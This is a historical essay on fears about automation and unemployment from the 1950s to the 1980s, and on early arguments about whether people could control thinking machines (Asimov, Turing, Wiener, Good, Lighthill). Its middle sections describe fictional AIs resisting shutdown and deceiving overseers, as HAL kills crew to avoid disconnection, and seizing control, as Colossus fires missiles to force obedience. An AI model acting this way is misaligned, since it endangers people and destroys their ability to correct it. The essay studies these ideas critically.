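Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in publicity at General Electric, put such a country into his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), and had a character credit Wiener with the idea. In the novel, as in Wiener's letter, war speeds up automation. While the workers are away fighting, managers and engineers learn to run the factories without them, and they don't need the workers back when the war ends. The title refers to a piano that plays by itself from a roll of paper. Three young engineers once recorded the movements of Rudy Hertz, a skilled lathe operator, on tape, and machines that replay the tape have since replaced him and men like him.

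In Vonnegut's novel, the workers displaced by machines have enough to eat, as well as houses, appliances and medical insurance. They choose between the army and a public works corps that mends roads. They are miserable because nobody needs anything they can do, and their children can escape only by scoring well enough in tests to become engineers or managers. Vonnegut in effect accepted the abundance that Domin and Keynes had predicted, but agreed with Alquist about what living with it would be like.

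In *Player Piano*, people rebel rather than machines. They smash machines across the town of Ilium, then happily begin repairing a drinks machine before the authorities have retaken the town. The novel therefore keeps the first half of *R.U.R.* and drops the second. A computer does decide how much of everything the country should make, and the president has no part in the decision, but Vonnegut uses this mostly for comedy.

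### The Triple Revolution

By the mid-1950s "automation", meaning a machine's performance of a task with little or no human direction while it runs, had become the usual name for the subject, though the word "robot" still appeared in headlines. In April 1955 Computers and Automation, a trade magazine, carried an article called "Automation Puts Industry on Eve of Fantastic Robot Era" next to a report to the car workers' union. Yet labour leaders did not ask for automation to stop. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* quotes a congressional subcommittee that was gratified to find that no witness, including the union representatives, opposed automation.

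Unemployment made people uneasy again. It had been about 3 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and it settled at a higher level after each recession. In March 1964 a group of writers, scientists and activists blamed computers in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names the memorandum's main drafters as W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a car worker from Detroit.

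The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) thought that combining computers with self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Most people could buy things only because somebody paid them to work. When machines replaced workers, those workers could afford little more than necessities, so factories made fewer goods and other people lost their jobs too. The country could then have idle factories and poor families at the same time. The committee asked for "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family, whether or not they worked.

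The committee noted that output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, faster than before, and that a durable machine might cost only a third of the yearly wages of the person it replaced. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent in the 1960s, but that figure left out anyone who had given up looking. The committee estimated that more than eight million people without jobs wanted work, twice the official number of unemployed. About 30 per cent of black teenagers in the labour force were unemployed, and the committee warned that the civil rights movement was demanding entry to a system of work and wages that was disappearing.

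For the years of transition, "The Triple Revolution" proposed public works, cheap housing, 100,000 more teachers a year, and government licences to regulate how fast cybernation spread. Theobald and Boggs dissented from this part in a footnote because they expected machines to take most of the new jobs too. Their position was more consistent, because if public works could employ the displaced workers, machines had not made them unemployable, and the country might need more spending rather than a new basis for income.

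The memorandum also discussed the destruction of civilisation, but as a danger from nuclear weapons. Weaponry was the second of its three revolutions, and the third was the worldwide demand for human rights. The new weapons could "obliterate civilization" but could not win a war. The signers' fear about machines in 1964 was that they took jobs, and they did not suggest that people might lose control of the computers.

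### The commission's answer

The White House replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. He signed the law creating it that August. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and, after an early member died, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission existed "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

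In February 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It argued that unemployment would rise unless output kept up with the combined growth of the labour force and output per hour, less any fall in the hours people worked. For the late 1960s the commission expected the labour force to grow 1.9 per cent a year and output per hour 2.8 per cent, while hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. The economy would therefore have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising.

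On this account, a rise in unemployment could come from faster machines or from slower spending. The commission's figures pointed to spending.

| Period | Yearly growth of output | Unemployment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–53 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 1953–60 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 1960–65 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

Productivity in the private economy had grown about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, against 2 per cent in the decades before. Much of the difference came from farming. Outside farming, annual growth rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission concluded that change had sped up, but without a sharp break. The faster growth since 1960 that alarmed the Triple Revolution's signers was only slightly above the post-war trend, and productivity usually jumps as an economy recovers from a recession.

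Unemployment fell while the commission was sitting, which helped its case. The rate was 5.1 per cent when Congress created the commission and 4.0 per cent as it finished writing, and Conversable Economist (2014) gives 3.8 per cent for the month the report came out. Tax cuts and the war in Vietnam had raised spending. A supporter of the memorandum could object that military budgets were hiding the problem, since the signers had already argued that military and space contracts were propping up employment. But employers responded to the extra spending by hiring people. If machines had made several million people useless to them, they would have bought more machines instead, whatever the source of the spending.

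The commission distinguished the effect on total employment from the effect on individual workers. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, often in Appalachian towns with no other employer. Many who left the land were black southerners, who reached the cities just as machines were reducing the number of unskilled factory jobs open to them. The commission wrote that too many "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". In 1964, when the national unemployment rate was a little over 5 per cent, the rate ranged from 4.6 to 9.8 per cent by race and reached 17.8 per cent in the worst-hit age group.

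Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, centred his objection on these people in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary. He wrote that the economy had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year, yet no new jobs had appeared for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. He was too pessimistic about total employment, but growth alone could not retrain a former miner in West Virginia as an electronics technician and move him to another state.

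The commission and "The Triple Revolution" were closer on remedies than on causes. The commission recommended that government act as employer of last resort, pay families to move out of declining areas and guarantee an income floor. The floor was for families who fell behind in an economy that would still run on jobs. "The Triple Revolution" called for an income for everyone, arguing that such an economy was ending. Reuther and four other commission members added a note regretting that the report lacked urgency. They agreed that the problems of the next decade could be solved economically, and called the obstacles "essentially political". Wiener, who had warned Reuther in 1949, died in 1964, before the report appeared.

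### Why the alarm faded

Amy Sue Bix, in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), a history of the American debate from 1929 to 1981, gives a political explanation as well as an economic one. Through the 1930s, companies, scientists and engineers used advertisements, speeches and exhibits to try to persuade the public that mechanisation meant progress. The war then created jobs for almost everyone before the argument was settled. When automation revived the argument, most participants already assumed that the machines would come and workers would have to adapt.

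Economists focus more on how machines change the work that remains. David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), argues that commentators notice the tasks a machine takes over but overlook those it makes more valuable. A builder with a mechanical digger still needs someone who can drive it and judge where to dig, and that person digs far more in a day than a man with a shovel. This can raise both pay and demand for labour, but it helps only people who can do the remaining tasks, and their wages may not rise if many others can do them too.

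Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth compared the scares of two centuries in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). They found the predictions of lasting mass unemployment largely wrong, but warned against making light of what displaced workers went through. The unemployment rate is a poor measure of that hardship because it doesn't count a car worker who takes a badly paid job in a shop or a miner who stops looking for work. By the early 2010s about 70 per cent of American men were in the labour force, down from about 87 per cent in 1950. Longer schooling, longer retirement and the earnings of wives could account for much of the fall, so it is weak evidence that machines pushed men out. The losses are easier to see industry by industry. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an estimate that more than a million American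 factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, 160,000 of them members of Reuther's union.

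## The first arguments about controlling thinking machines, 1942–1965

While unions and economists argued about automation, a few story writers and mathematicians were asking whether people could control a machine that could think. Isaac Asimov, who was studying chemistry in New York when he sold his first robot stories, took up the question because other writers' plots bored him. He had read a great many stories in 1930s magazines about machines that become conscious and turn on their makers, which *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey by a teacher at Ithaca College, lists as an early theme. He later called the dread behind these stories the "Frankenstein complex", and he thought *R.U.R.* a terribly bad play. He objected that people put handles on knives and banisters on stairs, so a company that made robots would presumably build in safeguards too.

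### Robots that follow their rules

Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

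In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away and find him hours later running in circles around it. One of the engineers had given the order casually, so the Second Law drew Speedy towards the pool only weakly. His makers had also strengthened the Third Law because he was expensive. Gas near the pool could damage him, and the danger grew as he approached. At a certain distance the two laws balanced, and he could neither go on nor turn back. One of the engineers finally walks out into the heat, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him, and the First Law overrides the other two.

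Speedy works as designed, but his makers changed the strength of one law for a commercial reason and did not foresee how it would combine with a careless order. Most of Asimov's robot stories are puzzles about how sensible rules go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people work in mild radiation and robots keep dragging them out of it, so the management has some robots built without the clause that forbids them to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to.

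The laws also do not define "harm," so an engineer could not have implemented them from Asimov's wording. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines plan the world's production and decide for themselves what the word means, taking the First Law as a duty to humanity as a whole. Their small planning errors cause their opponents to lose their jobs but do little other damage. Calvin is rather pleased to conclude that nobody can stop the Machines, because they would foresee the attempt, and that nobody can know where they are leading humanity. Asimov disliked stories of revolt, but in this story humans lose control completely even though every machine obeys the laws.

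Jack Williamson was more pessimistic about the same idea in "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding in July 1947. The main character, Underhill, sells household robots in a small town until a rival firm's humanoids, which do everything better, ruin his business. The humanoids follow a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Since almost anything can harm somebody, they stop people driving, cooking and using tools. They treat unhappiness as a medical condition and cure the worst cases with brain surgery.

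Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. War had ruined his planet, and he wanted machines that nobody could use for killing, so he made their central brain impossible for any human, including himself, to tamper with. When he saw what the machines were doing, he could not correct them. His last attempt to destroy the central brain fails, the humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up contented and sure that he imagined the whole thing. Underhill assures the humanoids that he is happy too, and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

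The same machines take Underhill's work and, soon afterwards, his freedom. They are obedient in their own way and kill nobody, but their rule would still count as an existential catastrophe because nobody will ever again be able to choose anything else. Sledge made the mistake of assuming that he had worded the directive correctly and therefore removing every means of changing it.

### Turing expects machines to take control

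Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper described the general-purpose computer before anyone had built one, spoke twice in 1951 about the future of thinking machines. He gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with a teacher pressing one key for pleasure and another for pain. He then asked what would follow if such machines worked.

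Turing expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. He argued that the machines would not take long to outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

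Turing jokes here about his colleagues' fear of losing their jobs, then calmly predicts a few sentences later that machines will take control. His "therefore" skips a step, because he did not explain how greater intelligence would lead to control. A chess player can be much better than his opponent without gaining any power over him outside the game. Turing may have been thinking of the gradual handover that Butler described, since he did not mention a revolt.

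His other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), was milder. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour somebody could calculate. If the brain is such a machine, a suitable program could make a computer behave like a brain. He admitted that the brain might not be one, because quantum physics might make its behaviour impossible to predict even in theory.

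In his BBC talk, Turing considered the possibility that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. He said that even if people could turn off the power at strategic moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He called the prospect remote, though not astronomically so, and said, "If it comes at all it will almost certainly be within the next millennium." *Mocking AI Panic*, an article sceptical of such fears, combines this remark with his prediction that machines would take control, as if he had made both at once, although in the talk he allowed that people might stay in control.

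### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener gave the detailed argument that Turing had left out. In 1949, the year of his letter to the car workers' union, he drafted an essay for the New York Times, which did not print it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the draft, which predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" and compared computers to genies in bottles. He wrote that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

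A decade later he developed the comparison in a lecture in Chicago, which the journal Science published on 6 May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many dismissed Butler's prediction because they took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human correction. Wiener agreed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine, but argued that they might need far longer to understand it than it needed to act. Their criticism could then come too late to prevent the damage, just as a driver with working brakes can see a wall too late to stop.

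His evidence was a program that IBM had developed to play checkers. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. A learning program also periodically reviews earlier games and adjusts the weights to fit the wins better than the losses. After ten to twenty hours of play, the IBM program could beat the man who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy at finishing a won game. The programmer had chosen the factors it considered, but he no longer knew why it preferred one move to another.

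To stop a machine in time, people need information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal of where his limbs are, so he falls as surely as if he were paralysed. The sorcerer's apprentice in the old tale can make a broom carry water but does not know the words to stop it, and he might drown before he finds them. The owner of an automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum production might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

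Wiener also took examples from stories in which magic grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected such results whenever two agencies foreign to each other work together and one incompletely understands what the other wants. He concluded that if we use a machine too fast for us to interrupt, we must be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

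The danger Wiener described is greatest when people cannot interrupt a machine and have also stated its purpose badly. If they can interrupt it, they can usually correct the purpose, and if the purpose is stated exactly, the machine's speed does no harm. The bottle factory is therefore a rather weak example, because an owner who doesn't count his stock for six months is mainly responsible for the result. Wiener's military example is much stronger. He thought it quite likely that generals would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of "national survival", and no one would have time to correct it.

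*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Wiener's conclusion as an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Wiener had no solution, but he asked that people's understanding of their machines keep pace with what the machines could do, and he doubted that science always gained by rushing ahead. Shortly before he died, U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand. He replied that the danger was real and was mainly "intellectual laziness", since people were so dazzled by machines that they did not know what they could safely leave to the machines.

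### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who had lost to the checkers program, replied to Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960, in an article with the word "refutation" in its title. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human free will is an illusion.

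This argument is a good answer to *R.U.R.*, in which the Robot Radius wants to be master over people, but not to the bottle factory, which has no will and still ruins its owner by following his instructions. Wiener had chosen genies because they obey too literally in the stories, and he had not claimed that computers worked by magic.

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is also ambiguous. Every move the checkers program made followed from rules Samuel had written and games it had played, so in that sense he had put everything in. But he could not have foreseen all the moves, or he would not have lost. Wiener's argument depends only on this failure of foresight. Samuel also conceded much of the argument by allowing for "subsidiary intentions." Suppose officers tell a machine to win a war game on points, and it finds that sacrificing a city is the quickest way. The sacrifice follows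 from their instruction by rules they approved, though none of them intended it.

Samuel's claim that machines have no will is a stronger objection to another of Wiener's arguments. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As an example, he said that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a captured Greek already had wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason why a computer would acquire any. His point about badly stated purposes does not depend on this comparison and is stronger without it.

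Newspapers treated the dispute as a question of whether to be afraid. A 1960 headline shown by Freethink reported that "IBM experts" considered electronic brains no threat to man's world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The business press was less certain. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in Fortune in October, Burck (1964) traced the fear of computers to the sorcerer's apprentice, *Frankenstein* and the androids of science-fiction magazines, and suggested that the computer was making that fear more realistic.

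Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. In a letter and draft comments to P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". He thought Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. He was also relaxed about jobs, because the growing economy's demand for data processing had kept computers from displacing many more white-collar workers.

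In the same comments, however, Samuel praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid. Wiener's argument in 1960 was very close to it, because a machine that perfectly carries out a foolish instruction embodies somebody's stupidity. The two men agreed about where the danger came from but disagreed about how much a computer's speed and learning could add to it. The events of those twenty years supported Samuel's view, but they were a limited test because few computers then made important decisions too quickly for anyone to check.

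### Good and the intelligence explosion

In the early 1950s, Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, first raised in print the possibility that machines could design machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People would no longer need to work. Whether the result was "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so people had to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good thus connected the end of work with the possible end of humanity, as Čapek had done in his play.

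Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described how people might reach that point. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat", and efficient low-grade robots would cause unemployment, for which the machines would have to suggest remedies. In the next contribution to the same book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would gladly give up half their income to have a job.

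Good's fullest account was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

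*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, credits Good with adding rapid self-improvement to Turing's and Wiener's earlier warnings. Self-improvement makes Wiener's problem worse because people would have to correct a series of machines, each faster and harder to understand than the last.

Whether such a series would explode depends on how long each redesign takes. The figures below are an illustration and do not come from Good. In one case, the first redesign takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before it. In the other, every redesign takes ten years.

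| Redesign | Time it takes, if halving | Total time, if halving | Total time, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2nd | 5 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 3rd | 2.5 years | 17.5 years | 30 years |
| 10th | about a week | just under 20 years | 100 years |
| 20th | about ten minutes | just under 20 years | 200 years |

In the halving case, the time left before year twenty after each redesign equals the time that redesign took, so the series never runs past year twenty, however many redesigns it includes. Every redesign after the second happens in the last five years. In the constant case, machines keep improving, but there is no intelligence explosion.

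By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but it does not follow that each improvement would come sooner than the last. Designers may find the easy improvements first, and a new machine needs materials, factories and tests as well as ideas. Nobody could manufacture a computer in ten minutes, so the intervals between improvements could not keep halving. Faster redesigns would not guarantee large gains either. If the first redesign made the machine 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, an endless series of redesigns would leave it only about 21 per cent better than at the start.

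"Unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Good had been more careful in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. The book's editor added that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a long time even with a very good artificial intelligence. But even a limited explosion could matter, because a few quick redesigns might make a machine far too capable for people to supervise.

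Good also answered two objections. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, because human brains were easier to make by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no evidence for the figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by adding new equipment.

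Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the point about control outside science fiction, and wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Turing and Wiener had also drawn on stories, though neither mentioned Asimov's laws. All three took a possibility from fiction and had to find reasons for believing it. Good gave much fuller reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion than for expecting a docile machine.

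Gizmodo points out that quotations of Good's famous passage usually omit both the condition about docility and the paper's opening sentence, which claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, because the human race might become "redundant", a word that British English also uses for workers whose employers no longer need them.

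Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. He was wrong about the timing but closer about the design, which he expected to be a very large artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. It would learn partly from reward and punishment and be good with language.

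The condition about docility is hard to satisfy, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already docile. They could not easily check that advice, since the machine would reason far better than they do, so they would have to get its aims right beforehand. Good's 1959 formula, that machines should aim to serve human beings, is almost the directive that Williamson had given his humanoids twelve years earlier. Good expected people to teach the machine by rewarding and punishing it, much as Turing had imagined with his two keys, but neither explained how the teacher would find out which aim the machine had learned.

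## Films, forecasts and a presidential directive, 1968–2000

Soon after Good wrote that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously, Stanley Kubrick consulted him about very intelligent computers while preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Kubrick also asked Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, what a computer might look like and be able to do by 2001. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, named both scientists in his novel of the same title. In the novel, they discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains from neural networks, and the brains are far too complicated for anyone to understand in detail.

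### HAL, Colossus and Skynet

One such brain, HAL 9000, runs the spaceship in *2001*. HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna will fail. The two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it and agree in private that they may have to disconnect him, but HAL reads their lips. He kills one of them outside the ship and switches off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation. He then refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back in, saying the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it.

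A recorded message reveals, only after Bowman has disconnected HAL, that mission control had told HAL the purpose of the voyage and hidden it from Bowman. The film leaves viewers to connect this with the murders, but Clarke's novel explains the link. HAL's makers built him to report accurately, but his orders required him to deceive the crew. This conflict caused him to make mistakes, the mistakes led the crew to consider disconnecting him, and HAL, who had never slept, took disconnection to mean death. Neither Good nor Minsky seems to have supplied this motive, which is close to the plot of Asimov's "Runaround". In that story, the robot Speedy is caught between two rules and only runs in circles. HAL could do more harm because he controlled the airlocks.

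In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until it is restored. They then merge and promise an end to war, famine and disease for as long as people obey. Colossus is still preventing war, as its makers intended, but they did not tell it to leave people free. Its designer, Charles Forbin, repeats Sledge's mistake in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" of making a machine impossible to correct before seeing it work.

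In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that a network of defence computers became intelligent and saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. The 1991 sequel adds that the operators of the network, Skynet, panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian reply to kill its enemies at home.

Mission control could have prevented HAL's breakdown by not ordering him to lie, and Forbin could have kept a way to switch Colossus off. The first *Terminator* film suggests no such remedy, because its computer turns on people simply by becoming intelligent. It still became the standard picture of an AI takeover, though of the three films it explains least about why one would happen. In all three, as in *R.U.R.*, the machines can kill because people had already given them control of weapons or life support.

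### The Lighthill report

No laboratory of the time had anything like these machines. In 1967 Minsky had predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. By the early 1970s the head of Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most of the country's university research, wanted help deciding which AI projects to fund. McCarthy recalls in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the council's head turned to James Lighthill, a famous expert on fluid motion who said he had no previous knowledge of AI. Lighthill agreed to describe how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

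The Council published Lighthill's survey, with comments by four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular industrial tasks and to test theories of the brain, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, especially the building of general-purpose robots. Programs that succeeded on small problems failed on larger ones because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at every step has to consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead, and a trillion to look twelve. Programmers can reduce the number by building in human knowledge, but then they have supplied much of the intelligence themselves.

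John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose. McCarthy said researchers were studying how any system, living or not, can solve problems, and that this was worth doing apart from robots or brains. British funding shrank despite his reply. Lighthill also argued in a televised debate that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. One opponent was Donald Michie of Edinburgh, whose laboratory had one of the most advanced robots in the world. It could slowly assemble a toy car from wooden parts.

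Researchers who worked with such machines had little reason to worry about Good's intelligence explosion. A warning that a machine might outwit its makers sounded like another of the exaggerated promises that had embarrassed the field. But Lighthill's evidence was about how soon anyone could build a generally intelligent machine, and he did not examine whether people could control one. Many researchers dismissed Wiener's question about control because progress was slow, though slow progress was only a reason to postpone it.

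### WarGames at the White House

The idea of a computer starting a war reached the American president through the comedy thriller *WarGames* (1983). In the film, the air force finds that many of its missile crews will not turn their keys in a drill, so it replaces them with a computer that has learned strategy by playing games. David Lightman, a schoolboy looking for unreleased video games, breaks into the computer from his bedroom and asks to play "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer keeps playing after he hangs up and tries to launch real missiles to win. It stops only after running through every strategy and finding no winner.

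According to BRG's *Nervous System*, *WarGames* writers Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned in 1967 that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. Ware told them that a break-in like the one in the film was a real risk. The film was a hit, and *Falken's Maze* (Grasso, 2016) credits it with giving mainstream audiences their first look at the computer technology that would soon enter their lives.

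Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, he put down his notes, described the plot at length and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" The TWZ article and MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* both take the scene from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. In Kaplan's telling, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought.

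On 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, a National Security Council working group met for the first time to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. A CIA note of 7 September, filed with a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records the meeting. The official who wrote the note did not mention the film but pointed out that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope. If Reagan's question affected the policy, it most likely did so through this addition. But the government's growing dependence on computers was another reason to include them, and the 1977 directive might have needed revision anyway.

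The final text of Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, is dated 17 September 1984. It warned that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could intercept messages or gain unauthorised access to government computers. It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, responsible for protecting these systems. It also extended protection to sensitive but unclassified information and told the government to encourage private companies to secure theirs. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, called the directive a positive step for national security information.

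The directive dealt with people breaking into computers, not with computers escaping human control. *WarGames* shows both dangers. Lightman's break-in begins the crisis, but the missiles might be launched because commanders have given the decision to a machine that cannot tell a game from a war, the example Wiener used in 1960. Reagan's officials acted on the first danger, for which they had an expert's warning, known weaknesses and agencies ready to take charge. The film is therefore good evidence that fiction can prompt a government to act, but it gives no reason to think that governments of the 1980s worried about loss of control.

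### Horses, tractors and the end of work

In 1983, the year *WarGames* was released, American unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought computers might make such rates permanent. He had already compared workers with horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on testimony to Congress. In 1982, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints, he predicted that human labour would cease to be the "principal factor of production". He expanded the argument in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces.

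Like Wiener, Leontief thought that computers could replace mental work. He argued that wages had risen for two centuries because earlier machines needed people to guide them. A machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, much as tractors had replaced farm horses. He thought economists had no more basis for promising that displaced workers would necessarily find other work than for promising the same of the horses. Workers could keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower pay, just as farmers could have delayed replacing their horses by feeding them less. But machines would keep improving, and wages could not fall below what workers need to survive.

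Leontief also explained why the employment figures did not yet show this. As people grow richer they spend more on services, and the new service jobs were hiding the losses to machines. He argued that this shift must slow once services make up most of the economy, and he expected the losses to prevail after that. As a remedy he proposed shorter hours, longer schooling and earlier retirement, with public payments to make up the lost income. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put all twenty million out to pasture at public expense. He opposed making employers pay for the remedy through higher wages, because more expensive labour would speed up the adoption of machines.

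A horse can do only a few kinds of work, but a laid-off farmhand can learn to drive a lorry or keep accounts. Comparing workers to horses therefore makes sense only if machines can do the new jobs too, as Wiener had feared, and the computers of 1983 were far from able to. A National Academy of Sciences panel took the opposite view of unemployment at the time. Its chairman told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that technology was "not the problem but the solution to unemployment", because American factories were losing to foreign competitors by adopting new machines too slowly.

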